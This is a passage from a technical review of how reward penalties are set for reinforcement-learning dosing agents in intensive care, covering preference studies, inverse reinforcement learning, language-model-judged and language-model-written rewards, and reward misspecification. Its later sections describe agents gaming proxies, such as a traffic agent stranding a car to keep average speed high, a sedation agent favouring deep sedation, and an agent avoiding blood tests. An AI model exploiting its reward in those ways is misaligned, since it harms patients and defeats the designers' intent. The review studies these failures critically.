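| Alonso-Coello and colleagues | Doctors | 3.3 (median) | 0 to 17 |
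| Rusin and colleagues | Patients | 4 (median) | 2 to 5 for the middle half |

These differences are large enough to change the dose. For the example patient, the weighted sum favors the full dose once a stroke is weighted as heavily as about 2.7 bleeds. In the Polish study, a patient at the lower quartile, with a rate of 2 bleeds per stroke, would get the reduced dose, and one at the median would get the full dose. The comparison is only illustrative, because the people interviewed were not critically ill and the bleeds they imagined may have been milder than those in intensive care.

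### Choice experiments

Many people find it hard to name a number of acceptable bleeds, so a *discrete-choice experiment* asks them to choose between complete treatments instead. One treatment might have a lower risk of death but a higher risk of disability. A statistical model fitted to many such choices estimates how much each risk contributed to the decisions, and the ratios between these contributions are the exchange rates between the risks.

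Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*, gave 12 such choices to 307 patients in China, Taiwan and South Korea. On average, participants valued a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of severe disability as much as a 0.36-point reduction in the risk of death. The figure was 0.25 for mild or moderate disability and 0.18 for an event that caused no lasting disability. One death was therefore equivalent to about 2.8 severe disabilities, or 5.6 events without lasting disability.

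The survey described outcomes by their consequences and did not ask people to weigh strokes against bleeds. A designer could do the same, so that a brain bleed and a blocked vessel that leave the same disability get the same penalty. This would also avoid giving a fatal brain bleed the same weight as a bleed that needs only a transfusion.

The numbers warrant caution. Severe disability counts only twice as much as an event without lasting disability, which is surprising if participants understood the descriptions. Most finished the experiment in under five minutes. When a choice appeared a second time, 71% gave the same answer. The average participant was 48, much younger than most people with atrial fibrillation. Several of the researchers worked for Daiichi Sankyo, which makes a drug for the condition.

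Lenert, Scherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Post-operative anticoagulation therapy after knee or hip replacement*, used a related method in which patients rated how strongly they preferred one outcome to another. On average, patients gave major bleeding and clots in the leg similar importance, and clots in the lung somewhat more. But few patients were close to that average. Of the 192 patients analysed, 47% were mainly concerned with clots, 32% put bleeding first but also considered clots, and 21% cared most about what the drug would cost them. The method used to sort patients will produce groups from almost any data, so the exact number of groups matters less than the finding that most patients differed from the average.

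People agree more about which harm is worse than about how much worse it is. *Physician and Patient Preferences for Oral Anticoagulation Therapy Decision Making* cites a survey of 937 adults with atrial fibrillation in five countries, all of which ranked preventing strokes first. This supports a higher penalty for a stroke than for a typical bleed, but doesn't establish how much higher it should be.

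### One weight for everyone or one for each patient

Supporters of a single population weight can point out that anyone can read the 1.5 in Singer and colleagues' formula, object to it and recalculate the result with another number. A single weight also gives patients with the same risks the same result, whichever doctor is on duty.

Weights based on average preferences can be consistently wrong for a large minority of patients. A penalty built on the averages in Lenert and colleagues' study would suit few of the patients in it. Someone also has to decide whose average to use. In Devereaux and colleagues' study of warfarin, patients were willing to accept about 70% more bleeds than doctors were, so a panel of doctors would have set a weight that many patients disagreed with.

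Individual weights avoid this, but the answers can depend on how the question is asked. I.M. Matters' *Decisional conflict* (2012) describes an experiment in Ottawa in which people imagined they had atrial fibrillation. Some read that their risks were "low" or "moderate", and others read the risks as numbers. Those given numbers chose warfarin or no treatment more often, and chose aspirin, the option in between, less often. Devereaux and colleagues also cite a study in which the recommended treatment varied significantly with how researchers elicited preferences.

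Defenders of individual weights point to several studies, cited by Devereaux and colleagues, in which people's limits stayed stable over time. They add that better explanations can reduce misunderstandings. Rusin and colleagues found that patients who sometimes skipped or interrupted their anticoagulant gave a median rate of 2 bleeds per stroke, against 5 for those who took it as prescribed, which suggests that the answers are meaningful.

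In the same study, patients with a rate below 4 died more often during follow-up (15.9% against 5.9%). Rusin and colleagues suggest that education could improve these patients' prognosis by making them more willing to accept bleeding. But these patients also had a higher risk of bleeding at the start, so some of their caution may have been justified, and the study cannot show that changing their minds would save lives. If a low rate comes from a false belief about the drug, a doctor should correct the belief before anyone enters the weight, but the designer should accept the answer of a patient who understands the risks and still gives a low rate.

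The strongest practical argument for using a population weight in sepsis is the time it takes to question each patient. Patient interviews in Devereaux and colleagues' study took 64 minutes on average, including consent and a test of mental state, and Lenert and colleagues' survey takes 20 to 30 minutes. A patient with sepsis may be confused or sedated, and relatives may not know how that person would compare a stroke with a bleed. Lenert and colleagues suggest that one or two well-chosen questions might be enough to identify a patient's group, but they did not test this in an emergency.

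A designer can simplify the problem by first finding the weight at which the decision changes. For the example patient, the doctor only needs to know whether the patient would accept about three major bleeds to avoid one stroke. If nobody can answer, a published population weight is a reasonable default, provided the doctor can see how close the decision was. Using the patient's answer requires a policy that accepts new weights at the time of treatment, because an agent trained on one fixed penalty cannot respond to it.

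## Penalties learned from records, comparisons and language models

Interviews and choice experiments are slow, and the people who take part are seldom critically ill. Hospital records contain thousands of decisions in which a doctor accepted one risk to reduce another, so some researchers try to infer the weights from those decisions. Others have a person or a language model judge which of two courses of treatment went better, or have a language model write the reward function.

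### Inferring weights from doctors' choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* runs the usual process backwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the policy that earns the most. The inverse method starts with records of what doctors did and looks for a reward under which their choices would have earned the most, or nearly the most. A typical version works like this:

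1. The designer lists the terms of the reward, such as organ failure, bleeding and stroke, but leaves their weights open.
2. The designer assumes that doctors chose nearly as well as possible, given the weights they had in mind.
3. An algorithm tries a set of weights, trains a policy on them and compares that policy with the doctors' choices.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights and repeats the comparison until the two are close.

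Suppose a doctor gave the example patient the reduced dose of heparin. If organ failure and a major bleed both have a weight of 1, that choice is best for any stroke weight w between 0.4 and about 2.7. Now suppose the same doctor gives a second patient the full dose. For this patient, the full dose would prevent 30 more strokes per 1,000 than the reduced dose, compared with 15 for the first patient, and the other differences are the same. The full dose is the better choice only if 10 + 30w is more than 50, so w must be above 1.33. Together, the two decisions imply a stroke weight between 1.33 and about 2.7.

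Further decisions narrow the range of rewards that fit, but never to a single one. Multiplying every weight by ten changes no decision, and neither does potential-based shaping. A reward of zero for everything fits any record, because it makes every treatment equally good. The designer therefore has to give the algorithm a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

The method also assumes that doctors expected the same risks as the designer does. A doctor might give the example patient no heparin because they doubt that it prevents strokes in sepsis, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence. An algorithm that uses the table's risks would infer that this doctor considers a stroke less than 40% as bad as a major bleed, even if the doctor fears strokes more than anything else.

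Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, made an early attempt to use the method in intensive care. A patient who stays on a ventilator too long risks complications, and one who comes off too early may have to go back on. The researchers started with 8,860 admissions from MIMIC-III and kept those in which the patient spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator and was successfully discharged. At each step, the agent chose whether to ventilate the patient and which of four levels of propofol, a sedative, to give.

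Doctors at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania guided the design of the reward. Its seven terms covered stable vital signs, sudden changes in them, coming off the ventilator, staying off it, being off it with poor oxygen readings, staying on it and going back on it. Only the weights came from the records. Because the data left out patients who died, the weights could not reflect how doctors balance these factors against a risk of death.

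Yu and colleagues first tried an algorithm that compared the average amount of each term under the trained policy with the average in the records, then adjusted the weights to close the gap. The algorithm did not converge. They explain that the length of a stay and the number of times a patient went on and off the ventilator also depended on shortages in intensive-care wards and on doctors' preferences. The records don't show whether a doctor ended ventilation early because another patient needed the bed or because the doctor thought it was best for the patient.

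They then switched to a Bayesian version, which allows for mistakes. It assumes that a doctor chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

e^(α × Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action under the weights on trial and α describes how consistently doctors pick the better option. If two actions differ in value by 1, doctors choose the better one 73% of the time with α = 1 and 95% of the time with α = 3. The algorithm starts with all weights equally likely, then raises the probability of those that make the recorded choices likely.

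This works well for random slips. But a habit that a whole unit shares appears repeatedly in the records, so the algorithm can only treat it as something the doctors value.

Yu and colleagues found that doctors' decisions depended more on vital signs such as heart rate and breathing rate than on the oxygen criteria emphasised in earlier agents. They suggest that the learned weights could lead to better treatment protocols. The finding is useful as a description of practice, but it is harder to see how it would improve it. If the doctors were close to optimal, an agent trained on a reward learned from their decisions can do little more than remove their occasional slips, and if they were not, the reward includes their errors.

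### Limiting the weights to those the records can test

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, use records more modestly. The designer proposes a set of weights, and the method checks the policy that results. Let V be the estimated value of that policy, V_low the lower end of its confidence interval and V_doctors the value of what doctors did, all scored with the proposed weights. The weights are *admissible* if they meet two conditions:

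- Consistency: V lies between V_doctors / (1 + ε) and V_doctors / (1 − ε).
- Evaluability: V_low is at least (1 − Δ) × V.

The first condition rejects policies that score far worse than doctors. It also rejects those that score far better, because a huge improvement often means the designer left something out of the reward. The second condition requires the records to contain enough similar treatment for a reasonably precise estimate of the policy's score. If a proposal fails, an algorithm searches for the closest weights that pass.

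The designer chooses ε and Δ, so these choices need justifying too. For positive values, an ε of 0.9 allows anything from about half the doctors' value to ten times the doctors' value. Prasad and colleagues used that setting in a test on ventilator patients from MIMIC-III, with penalties for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for having to go back on it and for unstable vital signs while off it. The table gives the adjusted weights in that order. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patient records that support the estimate of the policy's value.

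| Proposed penalty | Effective sample size as proposed | Effective sample size after adjustment | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Going back on the ventilator only | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
| Unstable vital signs only | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

Penalizing only long ventilation produces a policy so different from the doctors' that any estimate of its value is based on the equivalent of two records, even though the test set held 3,883 admissions. The adjusted weights raise this to only 13.

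In the third row, the adjusted weight on going back on the ventilator is −0.06. A negative weight turns the penalty into a reward, so the agent gains slightly when it takes a patient off the ventilator too early. Neither condition depends on whether the weights make clinical sense, so a doctor still has to check that.

Most of the admissible weights heavily penalise unstable vital signs off the ventilator, which favours keeping patients on it. Prasad and colleagues note that doctors tend to be cautious about ending ventilation and that this lengthens stays. They suggest that admissible weights can reveal such a bias, but an agent trained on those weights would continue it. They propose repeating the process, so that each new policy moves slightly away from current practice and produces data for the next one.

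The same limit would apply to heparin. If the hospital had given the full dose to few patients like the example patient, a stroke weight of 3 might fail the second condition, even though the patient might prefer the full dose.

### Learning from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs doctors who chose well, but *preference-based reward learning* can also use bad treatment, as the worse of two courses being compared. It needs only a judge who can tell which course went better. Developers train chatbots in a similar way, from people's choices between two answers.

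Let R_i be the sum of the rewards over course i. The usual model, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that the judge prefers course i to course j at

e^(R_i) / (e^(R_i) + e^(R_j)).

If R_i is 2 higher than R_j, the judge should prefer course i about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards at each step until the preferred courses have the higher sums.

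Having doctors compare thousands of courses would be expensive. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. Its method, CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards), draws on discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a patient's hospital stay.

The data covered 25,370 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-IV. For each one, the language model GPT-OSS-120B reads the history of the illness, the account of the hospital stay, and the patient's diagnosis, condition, destination and instructions at discharge. It also receives the patient's initial SOFA score, length of stay and dialysis status, but no tables of laboratory results. It then scores the stay:

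- 1: died suddenly or early, perhaps avoidably
- 2: died after a long or expected decline
- 3: survived with severe lasting damage, or close to death
- 4: survived with a partial recovery
- 5: survived with a good recovery

The model also rates, from 0 to 1, how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment. Three doctors scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. They agreed exactly with the model about as often as with each other (72% and 74% of the time), and nearly all the other scores were one point apart.

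In each pair of stays, the one with the higher score counts as preferred. A neural network learns a reward for every four-hour step from 48 facts about the patient and the doses of fluid and vasopressor. For a pair with a score gap of Δ and relevance ratings of η_i and η_j, training minimises

Δ × η_i × η_j × log(1 + e^(m − (R_i − R_j))).

This quantity becomes small once R_i exceeds R_j by more than the margin m, which grows with the score gap. The factor in front gives more weight to pairs with larger score gaps and more informative summaries. For example, a pair with scores of 5 and 2 and ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a factor of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, while a pair with scores of 5 and 4 and two ratings of 0.5 has a factor of 0.25. Another term keeps the rewards from growing too large.

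CN-PR can detect harms that a SOFA-based reward misses. For example, a discharge summary will normally mention a stroke that paralyses an arm, and survivors with a catastrophic, irreversible neurological deficit get a score of 3 under the prompt. But the score covers the whole hospital stay, while the network receives data only from 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis to 48 hours after it. A stroke on day six therefore lowers the rewards for the first days, even if it was unrelated to what happened then.

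The five-point scale also sets trade-offs between outcomes. An expected death and survival with severe damage are one point apart, as are a partial and a good recovery. At equal relevance, training gives both kinds of pair the same margin and influence. The scale also ranks a sudden death below an expected one. There may be good reasons for these choices, but Tan and colleagues made them in the wording of a prompt, where few doctors would look.

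### What the CN-PR results show

To test the reward, Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm to train agents on CN-PR and on three older kinds of reward. They measured how far doctors' doses were from each agent's recommendations. The table shows the change in outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in this distance, adjusted for age, SOFA score, other illnesses, lactate, shock index and ventilation.

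| Agent trained on | Days alive without organ support (first 7 days) | Hours until shock resolved | Odds of death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.84 | +7.8 | × 1.62 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | −0.64 | +5.4 | × 1.65 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 | × 1.65 |
| NEWS2, a score based on vital signs | −0.49 | +6.5 | × 1.36 |
| Nothing (random choices) | +0.21 | −4.2 | × 0.99 |

Patients whose treatment was closer to the CN-PR agent's recommendations had more days without organ support and came out of shock sooner, and these associations were stronger than for any other agent. For mortality, CN-PR did about as well as the survival-only reward. The researchers retrained the agents on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam and found a similar pattern, but CN-PR's advantage was smaller. In that group, each standard deviation of distance from the agent's recommendations was associated with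 0.59 fewer days without organ support for CN-PR and 0.52 fewer for the survival-only agent, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Tan and colleagues stress that these associations may not be causal. For example, the random agent's recommendations have no clinical merit, yet patients whose treatment differed more from them came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner. Random choices average out to a medium dose of each drug, so the patients whose treatment differed most were probably those who received little treatment because they were less ill.

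The CN-PR agent may benefit from a similar effect. It recommends little treatment for milder cases, so patients who received a lot are far from its recommendations, and they may have been sicker in ways the adjustment missed. Two of the outcomes also partly measure treatment. A day on a vasopressor can't count as a day without organ support, and shock counts as resolved only after 12 hours without a vasopressor. Because the agent uses few vasopressors, patients whose treatment was further from its recommendations will tend to have worse results on both outcomes, whether or not the drugs did any harm.

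The reward may have the same problem. It favours moderate doses for patients with a SOFA score above 15, but penalizes every increase in dose for those below 5. Sicker patients get more drugs and have worse discharge summaries, so the network could learn to penalize the drugs for the effects of the illness. A reward learned from data can therefore penalize noradrenaline much as the original SOFA score does by rule.

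### A reward written by a language model

In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the reward as code. Their method, medR, first gives the model statistics about each measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and treatment. The model then picks the seven most useful measurements. The researchers repeat this several times, keep the measurements that appear in at least 60% of the lists, and have doctors check the result.

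The final list for sepsis was the SOFA score, lactate, base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), urine output, blood pressure and heart rate. The prompt tells the model to exclude measurements that closely follow treatment, because an agent could exploit them. The list still includes the SOFA score, which is partly based on vasopressor doses.

The model then writes 20 candidate rewards of the form

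r = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) − λC(action).

Φ is a *health potential*. For each measurement, the code scores how close the reading is to the healthy range and multiplies that score by a factor that shrinks as the reading gets older. It then takes a weighted sum of the results and scales it down as the stay goes on. C is a penalty that rises with the dose. The first two terms look like potential-based shaping, but they are not added to a survival reward, so the agent is trained only on the potential and the penalty.

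A sample sepsis reward that Xu and colleagues print shows how such code can weigh physiology against treatment. The potential runs from 0 to 1, physiology supplies a third of it, and it halves every 48 hours. The changes in potential telescope, so only the first and last states affect their sum. At the end of a 72-hour record, with γ = 0.99 per hour, decay and discounting reduce the last potential to about 17% of its size. The best and worst possible final physiology therefore differ by about 0.06 in total reward. Before discounting, the reward subtracts 0.0625 for an hour on the lowest vasopressor dose and 0.25 for an hour on the highest.

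An agent that optimised this sample exactly would rarely treat patients in shock. The training algorithm in the sepsis experiment would limit the harm because it keeps an agent close to treatments that doctors have given. But a reviewer of the code could easily miss the problem, because it appears only when the time decay, the discount factor and the dose penalty combine.

### Choosing a point on the frontier

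To compare the candidates before training an agent, Xu and colleagues calculate three correlations for each one on past records:

- *survival*: how closely total reward follows a figure that adds 1 for survival to the share of time when the SOFA score was less than 2 points from its starting value
- *confidence*: how closely total reward follows the freshness of the measurements
- *competence*: how closely total reward follows improvement in physiology, minus a charge for the dose

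These measures also contain weights. The first gives survival the same weight as a steady SOFA score throughout the stay. As written, it also counts recovery as a departure from the starting score, so a patient whose score falls from 12 to 4 loses credit for improving.

The method then keeps only the Pareto-optimal candidates, which requires no weights. These candidates form the *Pareto frontier*, and medR picks the one closest to a *utopia point*, an imaginary candidate with the ideal value on every axis.

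Measuring that distance reintroduces weights, because the result depends on the scale of each axis. Suppose one candidate scores 0.70 for survival, 0.50 for confidence and 0.60 for competence, and another scores 0.60, 0.65 and 0.60. If the utopia point is 1 on every axis, their distances are 0.71 and 0.67, so the second candidate ranks first. If the designer doubles the scale of the survival axis, the distances become 0.88 and 0.96, and the first candidate ranks first. Doubling an axis multiplies its squared shortfall by four, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of four.

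Leaving the axes unscaled also sets weights, because it treats a shortfall in survival as no worse than an equal shortfall in the freshness of measurements. Designers often rescale each axis to the range of the candidates' scores instead, but the weights then depend on which candidates the language model wrote. One extra candidate with a very low survival score would widen the survival range, so differences in survival between the other candidates would count for less.

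medR also uses its frontier to compare rewards, whereas a doctor would want to compare treatments. The chosen reward still combines physiology and dose into one number, at whatever rate its code sets, and the agent receives only that number.

### What the medR gains measure

Xu and colleagues tested medR on three tasks: fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients with respiratory failure, and dialysis intensity for 857 patients. They report scores 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than doctors' scores. They estimated the scores off-policy from old records, using a separate reward that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote for this evaluation.

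| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Trained on step-by-step measurements | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Trained on both | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

Scoring every policy with the same reward is fairer than scoring each with the reward it learned from. But a 77.3% gain under DeepSeek-R1's reward does not mean 77.3% fewer deaths or any other benefit a patient would recognise. The percentage also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In sepsis, medR's 77.3% gain over doctors is a difference of 42.13 points. If the reward gave every policy 45.5 points less, doctors would score −100 and the same difference would be a gain of 42%.

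Simple rewards did nearly as well as medR on two of the tasks. In sepsis, the step-by-step reward based only on the SOFA score achieved a 76% gain over doctors, with a confidence interval that overlaps medR's. In dialysis, a reward based on survival alone scored within a quarter of a point of medR. The evidence for medR is stronger in ventilation, where it clearly beat all three hand-made rewards.

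### Who makes the value judgement

Supporters of learned rewards argue that they are less arbitrary than constants picked by a designer. The hand-made sepsis rewards described earlier set one death equal to anything from 15 to 240 SOFA points, with no data to justify either figure. Learned rewards contain real information from the records. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and retrained the reward, its correlations with outcomes almost disappeared. The reward trained on unshuffled scores had a correlation of 0.48 with days free of organ support, compared with 0.30 for the reward based on SOFA and lactate.

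Critics can reply that someone still makes the value judgement. In inverse reinforcement learning, the doctors whose decisions are in the records make it, and they work in few places. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* found six intensive-care studies of treatment decisions, two of which used inverse reinforcement learning. All six used American patients, and five used versions of MIMIC, which covers one hospital in Boston. In CN-PR, the people who wrote the five-point scale and the doctors who wrote the summaries make the judgement. In medR, the penalty for an hour of vasopressor comes from a language model.

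None of these methods involves asking patients. In Devereaux and colleagues' study, patients accepted more bleeds per prevented stroke than doctors did. A reward learned from doctors' prescriptions would probably reproduce the doctors' lower tolerance for bleeding. It would also be harder to challenge than a published weight, because no single number in a neural network sets the trade-off.

The critics are right about values, but learning can still improve on a guess about how a measurement relates to recovery. A designer can also recover some of the lost transparency by using the trained reward to score pairs of courses that differ in only one harm, then calculating the exchange rate between harms from the differences in score. This works only if the reward's inputs include that harm. CN-PR's network has no input that records a stroke, so a designer couldn't calculate its exchange rate between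 bleeds and strokes, and it would be a poor choice for training an agent that doses heparin.

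## What goes wrong when a policy optimises the penalty

A penalty can rank past courses of treatment sensibly and still produce a bad policy. Doctors chose the treatments in the records for their own reasons, whereas an agent chooses treatments because they score well. Any gap between the score and the patient's interests therefore matters more once an agent starts optimising the score. Such gaps arise in four ways:

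- *A wrong weight.* The penalty includes every harm but sets a poor exchange rate, so the agent accepts too much of one harm to avoid another.
- *An omitted harm.* The penalty leaves a harm out, so the agent can cause any amount of it without losing points.
- *A proxy that comes apart from the outcome.* A measurement follows the outcome under ordinary treatment, but some treatments improve the measurement without helping the patient, and the agent learns to choose them.
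- *A rare harm lost in the average.* The penalty counts the harm, but few patients are at risk, so small gains for everyone else outweigh large losses for those few.

### Wrong weights and omitted harms

Omitting a harm from the penalty can be much worse than misjudging its weight, as the example patient with sepsis and atrial fibrillation shows. Suppose that organ failure, major bleeding and stroke are equally bad, and add a fourth option, an excessive dose of heparin. Its invented risks are 0.265 for organ failure, 0.60 for bleeding and 0.015 for stroke. The table shows each option's penalty when the designer gives bleeding the correct weight of 1, gives it a weight of 0.25, or omits it.

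| Weight on bleeding | No heparin | Reduced dose | Full dose | Excessive dose | Choice | Penalty of that choice at the correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.365 | 0.390 | 0.880 | Reduced dose | 0.365 |
| 0.25 | 0.365 | 0.328 | 0.315 | 0.430 | Full dose | 0.390 |
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.315 | 0.290 | 0.280 | Excessive dose | 0.880 |

With a bleeding weight of 0.25, the agent chooses the full dose, which causes 25 more harms per 1,000 patients than the best option. With a weight of zero, it chooses the excessive dose. Compared with the full dose, this prevents five cases of organ failure and five strokes per 1,000 patients but causes 500 more major bleeds. A weight of 0.25 is far too low, but it still stops the agent from choosing the excessive dose because the penalty rises as bleeding becomes more common. A heparin agent whose penalty has no bleeding term is therefore riskier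 than one whose penalty gives bleeding too little weight.

Simulations also suggest that wrong weights are often the less serious fault. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for agents in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They trained agents on each faulty reward, or proxy, and scored them on a separate reward they had defined as the true one. They repeated the training with neural networks up to thousands of times larger to see whether more capable agents did better or worse on the true reward.

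| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different goals standing in for the right ones | 4 | 3 |
| Right goals, measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 |

The second row includes a pandemic agent whose reward left out the political harm of restrictions, so the row covers omitted harms as well as poor substitutes. Nine proxies are too few to establish how often each fault does damage, especially since the researchers designed the faults. Faults that seem harmless may also do damage with longer training. In the Atari game, an agent with too small a penalty for jerky movement did not get worse as its network grew, but its true reward rose and then fell as training continued.

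### How bad an omitted harm can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when leaving something out of a reward leads to disaster. Their model makes five assumptions:

1. The state of the world consists of L attributes that a person values. Their utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they cannot all be high at once. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a function that rises with every attribute.
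3. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.
4. The agent's reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
5. The agent keeps changing the state until its reward is as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward, and score higher.

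This may not be a disaster, since the lowest value of an omitted attribute might be tolerable. The second theorem covers the case where it is not. It requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This usually holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns. If the requirement is met, the agent will push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

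Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not discuss drugs, but their model fits the heparin example if the attributes are the patient's chances of avoiding each harm. Their first theorem predicts that an agent whose penalty omits bleeding will choose the option with the highest risk of bleeding. The agent in the example does so, picking the excessive dose if it is available and the full dose if not. Reweighting organ failure and stroke would not change this as long as both weights stay positive, because both risks fall with every increase in the dose.

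The second theorem depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall, so limiting the dose reduces the harm from omitting bleeding but does not prevent it. Omitting bleeding raises the patient's penalty by 0.025 if the agent cannot exceed the full dose, and by 0.515 if it can give the excessive dose.

The protection the limit gives depends on the drug and the patient. A dose that is safe for most people can kill someone who has just had a bleed in the brain. A limit on each four-hour dose also doesn't cap the total dose over a stay, which matters for any harm that builds up with exposure. If doses within the limit can still kill a patient, the omitted attribute can fall low enough for the theorem's warning to apply to that patient.

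Two of the assumptions may also be too pessimistic for medicine. Some treatments improve several outcomes at once, so an agent can raise its reward without worsening the omitted harm until it runs out of such improvements. Many offline agents stay close to the doses doctors gave, so they fall well short of the highest possible reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer one solution for a person who can never list everything they care about, which is to revise the reward as the situation changes. Each revised reward should contain the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the gain in utility for a given amount of the shared resources. If the agent wastes nothing, small increases in such a reward also increase the person's utility. This guarantee holds only near the current state, so the person has to intervene before the agent has moved far. A doctor could add bleeding to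 the penalty when a patient's haemoglobin starts to fall, but a heavy bleed can harm the patient in the four hours between decisions.

### Proxies that stop following the outcome

A penalty can include the right harms and still fail because it relies on a proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the problem for language models trained on people's preferences, using the formula

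r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is the quality that matters, s is a feature that earns reward without contributing to q, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned.

The same formula, αq + (1 − α)s, can describe a sedation agent rewarded for low pain scores. Let q be the patient's real comfort and s the depth of sedation, both from 0 to 1, and let α be 0.8. Depth adds to the reward because a deeply sedated patient reports little pain. Light sedation with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 earns 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. Deep sedation with q = 0.75 and s = 1 earns 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80, so the agent chooses deep sedation.

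If doctors seldom sedate patients deeply, s hardly varies in the records, and the pain score appears to measure comfort very well. It stops doing so only when an agent starts to recommend deep sedation. A high correlation between the score and comfort in past data is therefore weak evidence that the score will still measure comfort after optimisation.

The formula also limits the possible loss. Choosing the treatment with the highest r can lower q by at most (1 − α)/α times the range of s. That limit is 0.25 here, but with α = 0.5 it would be 1, the whole range of comfort. There is no limit if s is unbounded.

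In Pan and colleagues' simulations, most proxies correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, including some that led to worse results. The correlation was lower once the agents were fully trained, but usually still high. In one traffic simulation, agents were rewarded for the average speed of all cars, when the true goal was a short average journey time. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck. The change came suddenly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues found four such jumps among the five harmful proxies, so good results from a small agent may not carry over to a larger one.

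Their insulin experiment is closer to medicine. The simulated patient has type 1 diabetes, eats meals and wears a glucose monitor with some measurement error. Every five minutes, the agent uses the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses to decide how much insulin to give. The proxy is a medical measure of glycaemic risk, which reflects the chance of dangerously low glucose. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin.

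Agents with larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. At those prices, an emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so an agent that uses ten extra units a day has to prevent one visit about every 14 months to cover the cost. The agent is rewarded for lowering risk even when the extra insulin costs more than it saves. Unlike the traffic agents, the insulin agents showed no sudden jump.

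This example is less clearly a failure than the traffic one. The larger agents did what a doctor would normally want, and the "true" reward counts the hospital bill for low glucose but not the fear or injury it causes. A designer who cared only about health would call the risk measure the true reward and the cost a poor proxy for it. The experiment shows that an agent can do very well on one goal by sacrificing another, but someone still has to decide which goal matters.

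Deciding whether a proxy has failed also requires a standard of comparison. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) uses a reference policy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates its definition. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is *hackable* if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. For a dosing agent, the natural reference is what doctors already do. By this definition, an agent that improves every clotting time but causes more strokes and bleeds than doctors do has hacked its reward. Falling short of the best possible treatment does not count as hacking if the agent still improves on doctors' treatment.

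*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that an agent that orders tests could also influence the measurement by avoiding blood tests, since a bad result would lower its reward. It also describes an agent by Cheng and colleagues that chooses which blood tests to order, with separate rewards for the SOFA score, starting treatment after a test, informative results and cost. Doctors test very sick patients more often, and those patients tend to keep high SOFA scores whatever the tests show. The records therefore make frequent testing look harmful, and the SOFA reward discourages it in the patients who need it most.

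### A sedation agent with and without a penalty for death

Evidence from real patients is harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun a patient's stay with a different policy. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used data from 47,144 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV to compare an agent penalised only for pain with one penalised for both pain and death. Each hour, the agents chose doses of opioids and sedatives (propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine).

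The reward for each hour was

r = −w₁ × pain / (T × maximum pain) − w₂ × [last hour, and the patient died],

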